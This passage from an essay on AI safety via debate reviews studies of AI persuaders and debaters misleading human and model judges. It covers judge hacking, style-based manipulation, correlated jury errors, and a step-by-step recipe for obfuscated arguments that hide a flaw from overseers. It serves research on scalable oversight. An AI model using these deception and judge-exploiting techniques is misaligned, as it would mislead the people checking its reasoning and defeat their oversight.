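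These political studies can show whether accurate claims persuade better than inaccurate ones, but not whether true conclusions are easier to defend than false ones, because most political opinions can't be checked against a known answer. The questions with known answers are more informative about this. Jones and colleagues found that in the conversations where the advisor's record could not reveal the answer, AI advisors arguing for the truth persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 71% for those arguing for a falsehood.

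Part of this difference came from advisors giving up. Across the experiments, AI advisors abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. The hardest falsehood to defend was that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its tenth-day size on day five. The correct answer is day nine, and advisors assigned to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. Without the concessions, the overall advantage for truth fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the questions that produced the most concessions.

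In the last experiment's final conversations, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth but 33% when arguing for a falsehood. This fits the finding of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) that AI outperformed paid human persuaders more consistently when both argued for wrong answers. Experience with human liars may therefore make people too confident that they would notice a false argument from an AI.

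The listener's initial confidence mattered most. The estimated advantage for truth was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage grew mainly because people who were right became harder to persuade. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the advisor's chance of persuading them fell from 82% to 60%, while for people who were wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. This is probably because people who are confident and right often know something that conflicts with the false argument.

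Truth's advantage also depended on having a conversation. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among people without feedback, advisors arguing for the truth persuaded 81% of those who disagreed, while advisors arguing for a falsehood persuaded 48%. When participants saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer, they accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. The true answers were no more believable on their own, so the advantage must have come from the explanations or from the participants' chance to question them.

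Both views can therefore be right about different judges. People who know enough to test an argument are harder to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, while people who know too little are about equally easy to persuade of either. The critic test is meant for questions on which judges often know too little, so it can't assume they will favor the truth when they hear only one side. An opponent might help by giving the judge the facts needed to test the argument.

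## Does hearing an opponent protect people from being misled?

An opponent has a reason to give the judge the facts that a lone persuader leaves out. But the first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions more accurately, according to the research review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

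Longer debates did better. Michael and colleagues used human arguers, and their judges gave the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used language models as arguers and also found that debate helped. In both experiments the arguers could read a story that the judge could not, and much of the benefit of having an opponent came from its ability to quote the right passage.

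The judges' mistakes confirm this. In 52% of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist. An opponent removes that difficulty but may argue badly. Most of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates occurred because the debater on the correct side did poorly, often overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of debate mistakes, the honest debater could have made better use of the story.

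These are failures of the critic, and a better critic would reduce them, although better training would presumably improve dishonest debaters too. Other failures are the judge's. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates in which the judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. It traced 11 of the 12 errors in debates about logic puzzles to the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge did not act on it.

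### Verdicts that change in both directions

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion on the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics, and gave them 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim, which even a firm believer in masks might misjudge, is that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do.

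The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, asking questions along the way, and gave a second verdict. Each format had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Those averages combine changes in both directions. Among judges with mainstream views, the verdict went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. It went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in both formats. Having an opponent therefore helped these judges only by making them less likely to abandon a correct answer. Sceptical judges improved with debate, from 62.0% to 69.0%, but they also improved with consultancy, and the difference between the formats was not statistically significant.

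Because the judges gave a verdict beforehand, the data can serve as a trial run of the critic test. A consultant who argues against the judge's first verdict acts like a critic whom nobody answers, as in the single-reply version. In a debate, each side can answer the other, which is closer to the stable-reversal version. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report.

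| | Wrong verdicts reversed | Right verdicts reversed | Share of all reversals that corrected an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant opposes the judge's verdict | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) | 47% |
| Two debaters | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 63% |

The unanswered critic reversed wrong verdicts at a higher rate than right ones, so a reversal is some evidence that the first verdict was wrong. The evidence is weak, because a reversal multiplies the odds of an error by only 75/51, or about 1.5. The judges had also started out right more often than not, so most of the reversed verdicts (71 out of 133) had been correct.

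With two debaters, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3. Judges changed their minds less often, but a change was more informative. This is the best evidence so far that letting both sides reply makes the critic test more accurate. However, the test needs an experiment in which an argument has just persuaded the judges, and these judges based their first verdicts on what they already believed.

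The results also depended on who was judging. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded mainstream judges to abandon 61% of their correct verdicts and sceptical judges to abandon 39%. Hearing an opponent protected correct beliefs better than it corrected wrong ones. Among judges who started at least 70% confident, those who were right switched to a wrong answer 13% of the time with debate and 27% with consultancy. Those who were wrong corrected themselves 33% of the time with debate and 42% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

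### What if the lone adviser is usually right?

The comparison makes debate look better than it should, because consultants in these experiments are wrong about half the time. Elasky and colleagues observe that the encouraging results tend to come from settings like this and from ones where the judge can't see the evidence.

The COVID-19 data allow a rough estimate of how much the choice matters. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 84% of the judges' final verdicts were right. When the consultant argued for the wrong one, 37% were. If a consultant is right in a share r of cases, and judges respond as they did in the experiment, then

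accuracy with consultancy ≈ 84r + 37(1 − r).

This reaches the 70% that judges achieved with debate when r is about 0.7. Below that, judges are better off with an opponent, and above it they do at least as well with the single adviser. (People who knew that an adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, which would raise the 84 and lower the 37.)

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested advice of roughly this quality. They gave 192 people questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them that the model was correct most of the time but not always. Everyone could discuss each question with the model, and half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since it gives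 72% at r = 0.75.

One model wrote both arguments and no opponent took part in the conversation, so this wasn't a debate. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues also found that online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong, so access to other sources did not substitute for an opponent.

A person who wants good answers from a mostly reliable adviser may get little from hearing the other side. But the critic test is about cases in which the arguer is wrong and convincing, and in those cases the difference was between 37% and 70%.

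### Subjects the judges knew little about

Carro and colleagues instead picked subjects on which people would have only weak prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. They collected verdicts from 507 people across five experiments. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, whereas the judges in the COVID-19 study saw several.

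Accuracy among the 92 people who judged a debate alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who spoke with a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate group's improvement does not look like luck, although it started below 50% and a group that guesses badly the first time will usually do better the second. Guessing again would also have made about half of the group's correct answers wrong, but only 4 of the 38 people who were right at first (11%) changed to the wrong statement. Of the 54 who were wrong, 19 (35%) changed to the right one, so a reversal again multiplied the odds that the first answer was wrong by about 3. In the consultancies, people abandoned right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 44% and 41%, so a reversal was not evidence that the first answer was wrong.

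An opponent might help a judge with one claim without changing how the judge thinks about the subject. To test this, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people about a different claim after the debate. One debate concerned American policy towards supersonic airliners in the 1970s, and the later question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed had reason to choose the commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable with so few people.

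Language models were much less consistent judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be chance. Several others hardly changed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little information and could still lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

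### Winning by style

In the experiments so far, the debaters on the two sides wrote in much the same way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side a rhetorical advantage without changing the evidence. They generated debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use anything in the story but could not invent facts.

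Each debate had six turns, two each for describing the scene, arguing and rebutting. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways:

- Anchoring repeats a point from early in the debate so that it frames everything after it.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer by adding another supporting reason.
- Fallacy puts in faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
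- Jargon replaces plain words with technical or legal ones.

They applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the other side in others, so that they could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. Including the four unaltered debates, there were 68 in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

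The techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, that side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, because each was based on a fraction of the participants.

Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore describes techniques already selected for working on models, and an average long-winded or jargon-filled argument might have less effect. On the other hand, training a debater to win would also select for techniques that work, probably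 more strongly.

The second feature matters more for the critic test. When the researchers altered one side, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never had the chance to say that the argument rested on a false choice or that the legal vocabulary added nothing. The experiment therefore shows that such techniques can sway people when the opponent ignores them. A critic who replied to the altered argument might protect people better. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants said which side they thought was altered after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to find fault with the style of a side they have already rejected.

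The judges also had trouble with the mysteries themselves. Overall, their verdicts were barely more accurate than chance, and judges who are close to guessing are the easiest to sway. Verdicts were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. This 22-point gap is larger than the effect of any technique, but speaking order may not be the cause. Each story kept the same order throughout, with the real culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where the accuser went first may have been easier.

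Some judges did much better than chance. Among the 242 who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive and opportunity.

The studies by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues measured different things, though their titles seem to contradict each other. Carro and colleagues compared people's verdicts before and after a debate between evenly matched debaters. Liu and colleagues collected no verdicts before the debate and compared an altered side with an unaltered one. Debate can improve people's judgement on average and still allow a debater who knows their weaknesses to mislead them.

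### Errors that a debater can aim for

A clever debater may be able to find such a weakness in the judge every time. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines this danger. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it argues that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win, and that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. In a recursive debate, such as Alice and Bob's about the count of primes, the debaters' choices decide which small question the judge finally has to answer. The judge's accuracy on the worst question a debater can steer towards therefore matters far more than its average accuracy.

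Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of small questions, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to any of 20. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A debater who knew which questions the judge would get wrong could therefore mislead the judge in most debates.

If three judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 0.7% of the questions, and the debater's chance of finding such a question falls to about 14%. If all three make the same errors, the chance stays at 64%. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists reasons why people's errors are systematic, including limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. People share many of these weaknesses, so the debater's chance against a human jury would be somewhere between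 14% and 64%.

Kovařík and Carey had already distinguished a judge who is imperfect in predictable ways from one whom the debaters actively manipulate. Debaters could do this by finding a "bug" in the judge, or by bribery and threats. A jury could help against a bug that only some of its members have.

For juries of language models, researchers have measured how far errors overlap. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, a standard correction says that n judges are worth about

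n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, when nine independent judges of the same ability should have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. The overlap is greater still when one model fills every seat. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five.

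There is less evidence about juries of people. Carro and colleagues took participants who had judged the same debate separately and later sorted them into 72 groups of three. The groups' majority verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result in the study. Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individuals in an overlapping dataset were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so voting added between one and four points.

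After the debates, 75% of the verdicts from people who were at least 85% confident were correct, but these made up just over a quarter of the verdicts. In the consultancies, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, so a judge's confidence seems to be a better guide to accuracy when an opponent has had a chance to weaken it.

Human judges were no more accurate after talking to each other. In groups that discussed the question for three to ten minutes, 63.0% of verdicts were right before and 62.2% after. Among models, discussion could do harm. Carro and colleagues formed panels of identical models, instructing some to start from a correct belief about the subject and others from a mistaken one. In panels of three, a model that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a model that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels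 of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

A juror with the right answer may therefore be the one who gives in. That would weaken the critic test, because a single dissenting juror is often the only sign that an argument has a flaw. But the evidence is thin, since these jurors were copies of one model told what to believe, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for confidence. In panels of different models, those with the wrong answer gave in more often. Until someone tests juries on arguments designed to exploit them, it appears safest to use varied judges who vote separately.

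### Has the judge's mind settled?

All these studies fixed the length of the debate or let the judge end it, so any final verdict might have changed after one more statement. Asking the judge for a verdict after every statement, as Irving and colleagues suggested, shows whether verdicts are still changing when the debate ends. We can call this the convergence check.

Suppose 100 judges follow a debate of four statements. If 40 change their verdict after the first statement, 20 after the second, 8 after the third and 3 after the fourth, the debate was probably long enough, and a reversal is likely to be stable. If about 40 change their verdict after every statement, the final verdict depends mostly on where the researchers stopped, and we can't learn anything about the argument from a reversal.

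None of the three recent studies of human judges allows the check. Rahman and colleagues recorded one verdict before the first round and another after the third. Carro and colleagues did the same, but some of their participants gave one more verdict after a group discussion. About 10% of those participants changed their verdict, in nearly equal numbers in each direction. This suggests that most verdicts were fairly firm, but the participants had heard from other judges, not from a debater with a new argument. Liu and colleagues asked for a single verdict after all six turns.

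Michael and colleagues come closest to testing whether judges are more likely to be wrong when they stop before their view has settled. They counted the wrong verdicts from judges who stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Answering the question would also require the same count for right verdicts.

People who are asked repeatedly for a verdict may be reluctant to change one they have just stated, which would make their verdicts look more settled than they are. Researchers can avoid this by showing different people the same debate cut off at different points. The debates of Carro and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues suit this method well because both teams have made the finished texts public. One group could read the first four turns of a detective debate, another all six, and a third a version in which the opponent gets an extra turn to answer the altered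 argument.

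## When is an argument harder to refute than to make?

An extra turn helps an opponent only if the opponent knows what to object to. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes arguments that an opponent can't answer with a specific objection. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument for it has many steps, only a few are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that any given step is probably fine. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

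An obfuscated argument differs from a trick hidden in a long document because even the arguer doesn't know where the flaw is. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for them didn't notice. An opponent who knew what Moses knew could have pointed to those phrases, so equal access to the arguer's knowledge solves cases like his, but it doesn't help against an obfuscated argument.

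Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to be right, and exactly one is wrong. A critic who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and needs 500 checks for an even chance. If a judge initially thought the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound, 20 clean checks would lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49.5%. If 50 of the steps were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one about 64% of the time. Random checking therefore works for short arguments and for those that fail only when many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano fear that many important decisions can't rest on arguments of either kind.

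### A number nobody can factor

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes. In late 2026 there were rumours that an AI lab had broken encryption of this size, but Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence for them.

One can know that a number is not prime without knowing its factors. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, and this calculation doesn't involve finding its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can quickly run a test of this kind on a 617-digit number.

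In the debate, the honest side says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, because a test says so and there is a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest side picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from possibly itself.

The dishonest side chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest side knows that at least one is false but can't tell which, and the dishonest side can split each claim again in the same way. The smaller prime lies somewhere below the square root of RSA-2048, a square root that is 309 digits long. If the honest side always picked the half containing the prime, it would find it after about 1,000 choices and so factor RSA-2048. Guessing has practically no chance of success. Yet the refutation is short and easy to check, since the judge only has to divide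 RSA-2048 by the number the honest side names.

The dishonest side can also copy the honest side's complaint and say that the proof about the test contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this would work here. Barnes told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that the proof isn't very long and that finding a mistake in it would be easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds one, that counts in the proof's favour. The difficulty arises when the honest argument is also long.

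### Hiding a flaw from both sides

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Write X ⇒ Y for "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, the arguer picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Together they imply F, and exactly one of them is false. The arguer then defends each of them in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

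| Step | When the step is false |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Whatever the truth about A, B and C, exactly one of the four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be false. Every further split doubles the number of steps, so ten splits produce 1,024 steps with a single flaw. If the debate follows one branch at a time, the arguer states only two claims at each split, or 20 in total, but an opponent may have to investigate all 1,024 steps to be sure of finding the flaw.

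The arguer looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the arguer is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the answer easy to defend.

### The physics debates

The problem came up in physics debates that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how people who understood the physics argued about questions from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who didn't. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes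 on a debate.

Barnes argued both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

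The team wanted a method that would still work on subjects the judge doesn't understand, where the judge can decide only small, specific claims. So they didn't rely on the judge comparing the two arguments as wholes, though in this case the judge could have done that and preferred the one about perpetual motion.

Barnes and Christiano later concluded that, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The evidence for this is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not firmly established the claim by experiment or systematically asked other experts to search for the flaws.

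### Why not distrust long arguments?

A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject many sound ones, because an expert explaining something to a layperson has to spell out steps that another expert would skip. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half the argument filled in. The biggest disagreement over any single claim was between a probability of 96% and one of nearly 100%. If 30 independent claims are each 96% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%, so the judge would have to make distinctions too fine for a layperson.

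Asking whether an argument has any imperfections doesn't help much, since sound arguments have them too. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes an AI judge that is told every published proof has imperfections and asked to grade how serious they are. In a test on 30 proofs, the judge had an 81% probability of giving a proof with a known flaw a worse grade than a sound one.

The honest side could try to persuade the judge that the argument is of a suspicious type. Barnes thought she might manage this in mechanics, where arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, but she told Filan that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. The judge could also return "undecided", but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw. If a dishonest debater can always get a draw, debate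 is useless for hard questions.

### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

The PSPACE theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could use their expertise to go straight to the flaw, even in an argument far too long to write out, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can run only polynomial-time computations, the guarantee covers only the class MA (Merlin-Arthur), in which Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it in polynomial time with the help of random choices. We can then trust a conclusion only if the debaters could check the whole argument for it with the computing power they have.

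Debate still saves the judge a lot of work on arguments that fit the budget. The arguer writes out every step, the opponent reads them all and points to a bad one, and the judge checks only that one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a proof that, with this method, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Under these conditions, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because the honest side needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

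The trouble starts when an AI system's own reasoning is short but a version that humans can follow is not. If the system takes 1,000 steps and each needs a million human-readable ones, the full argument has a billion steps. Expanding only the disputed steps would save nearly all of that work, but it also lets the arguer use the recipe above. (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes rules meant to prevent this.)

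### When the critic knows what is wrong

An argument can also take more words to refute than to make, even when the critic has already found the flaw. In the physics debates, one side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice does sink lower, but the tub overflows only if the ice and air together had been displacing less water before the air escaped. "The iceberg" meant the ice alone when the opponent attacked the first part of the argument, but included the air when the opponent attacked the second. Explaining this change in meaning took more words than the debaters had.

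The team's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. If the opponent asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy can't choose the more convenient answer, because it has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. The opponent can then attack the part that the copy's answer makes false, or show the judge the contradiction if its answers vary. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but it can't expose an obfuscated argument, since the copy can't locate the flaw.

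An arguer can also mislead with statements that are all true. A letting agent might say that no tenant complained about the heating last winter, without mentioning that the flat was empty. If the rules make the opponent attack a single statement, the opponent has no false one to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the statements together support, and the opponent can choose to dispute that instead.

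These tactics matter for AI systems trained on human approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training increased both vague wording and paltering.

An argument can be hard to refute simply because it makes so many claims. The encyclopedia article *Brandolini's law* quotes Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, on debunking a popular video about COVID-19 by a pineapple importer. Yates had to check every claim, call experts, transcribe the interviews and write a readable text. He could find each error, but when a video gives a dozen separate reasons for its conclusion, refuting one leaves eleven. Refuting a single step would be enough to defeat an obfuscated argument, but the difficulty there is finding the flawed step.

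An expert may be right for reasons they can't spell out. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach will turn messy, and an AI system may rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. To verify that rule in a debate, the debaters would have to review the training data, which the system doesn't retain in detail. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. They don't expect better debate rules to solve this.

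### Has anyone measured the difference?

In 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, according to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019). The newsletter *Brandolini's Law* describes this as a general observation, not an empirical finding. Nobody seems to have tested it by timing some people as they make false arguments and others as they refute them.

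The nearest measurements come from programming and mathematics. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 wrong programs from programming contests and asked language models for an input on which each program fails. OpenAI's o3-mini, which could solve about 48% of the problems itself, found one for fewer than 9% of the programs. Showing the models a correct solution barely helped. But the researchers chose programs with subtle errors and removed those that random testing could expose. They also compared refuting a wrong program with writing a correct one, which is harder than writing a wrong one. The models are also old now. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that training models specifically to find counterexamples produced much better results in formal mathematics.

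*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports how long AI models took to respond while helping researchers find a mathematical counterexample. Responses to requests for verification averaged about 36 minutes, about 40% longer than the 26-minute average for exploration. The result was correct, however, so the gap may not be the same when refuting a flawed argument.

How hard a flaw is to find also depends on who is looking. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory manuscript in 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu presents as his group's own, then found an error using an older model. One part of OSVerify proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real.

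Even when a computer can easily check part of an argument, people may still have to do a slower check. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten mathematical results that OpenAI published with computer-checked proofs. A computer can confirm the proofs, but a specialist has to confirm that the formal statements mean what mathematicians think they mean. If specialists in a field have 100 hours a month for this and each result takes 20, they can check five a month, whether AI systems produce five or 500. Critics may therefore have time to check any one argument but not all of them.

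### Possible or affordable exposure?

An obfuscated argument passes the critic test with any critic we have the computing power to run, although a critic with unlimited computing power would expose it. Whether it counts as misleading depends on what we mean when we say a competent critic "could" reverse the verdict.

Cryptographers have a similar problem with hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A secure hash function should make it infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. But there are more texts than fingerprints, so such pairs must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that no hash function would therefore be secure if security required that no such program exist. People call a hash function secure when nobody knows how to write that program.

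If the critic test requires only that a critic could expose the flaw, every obfuscated argument is misleading, because a decisive reply exists, such as "step 614 is false". This matches ordinary usage, in which such an argument is misleading even before anyone finds the flaw. But nobody can apply the definition without finding the flaw, so it again requires an answer key.

A definition based on what a critic could feasibly expose can be applied, but its results change with technology. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 1024-bit keys have become cheaper to break while 2048-bit keys remain secure. A false argument that a 1024-bit number is prime may therefore become misleading years before the same argument about RSA-2048, even if the wording of both stays the same. A more serious problem is that the arguer can escape the label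 by making the argument harder to check, and an AI system rewarded for passing the test would have a reason to do so.

The test should use only critics with realistic resources, and report both the resources they used and their chance of finding a flaw. Testers can estimate that chance by planting errors in arguments and counting how many the critics find. Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the critics find no flaw in it. If they found 90% of the planted errors, the chance that the argument is flawed falls to about 9%. If they found only 2%, it falls only to about 49%, and the result should be "undecided".

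Repeating the test with a larger budget also helps. One reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weak forms of obfuscation are common, for example when someone asks for the best option and the arguer presents the best one found so far. An opponent with more time can often find a better one, so verdicts that keep changing as the budget grows are a warning. RSA-2048 would give no such warning, because extra effort achieves nothing until somebody finds a factor.

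Rogaway's own solution is useful for such cases. He recommends proving statements of the form "anyone who can break this system can also find two texts with the same fingerprint", which let us describe how hard an attack is without claiming that it is impossible. Similarly, we can say that anyone who could locate the false claims about RSA-2048 at every split could factor the number. Few arguments about physics or economics allow a proof like that, so many long arguments, including sound ones, would remain undecided.

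## Can rules of debate restore the critic's advantage?

Rules of debate can restore the critic's advantage for some arguments. Since 2023, researchers have designed rules under which a critic can beat a false argument without doing vastly more work than the arguer. Under the more recent rules, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw, but these rules work well only for arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite a few mistakes.

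Good debate rules need to be both complete and sound. Completeness means an honest arguer who is right can win, whatever the critic does. Soundness means an honest critic can win when the arguer is wrong, whatever the arguer does. If completeness fails, some good arguments will count as misleading under the critic test, and if soundness fails, some misleading ones will pass. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a judge who rejects every argument is perfectly sound.

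*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds a limit on effort. The honest side must win more than half the time using only polynomial time, even if the other side has unlimited computing power. One of the paper's protocols gives the honest side a 60% chance of winning. If the two sides repeat the debate 101 times, the majority result is right about 98% of the time.

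### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, the arguer writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that the critic disputes. People may disagree about that step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, the arguer is an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods, and it has to state the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the critic challenges this step, human raters look at the study. The arguer wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw, and otherwise the critic wins.

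Small errors in these percentages can add up over a long argument. The protocol therefore relies on a number K that limits their effect. If no single judgement's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the final answer's probability is off by less than K points. K can be about as large as the number of steps, and the number of human judgements grows with K², so for an argument of a million steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 1,000. The constant factors are also very large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so the theorem shows how the work grows but isn't a guide to how much a real debate would need.

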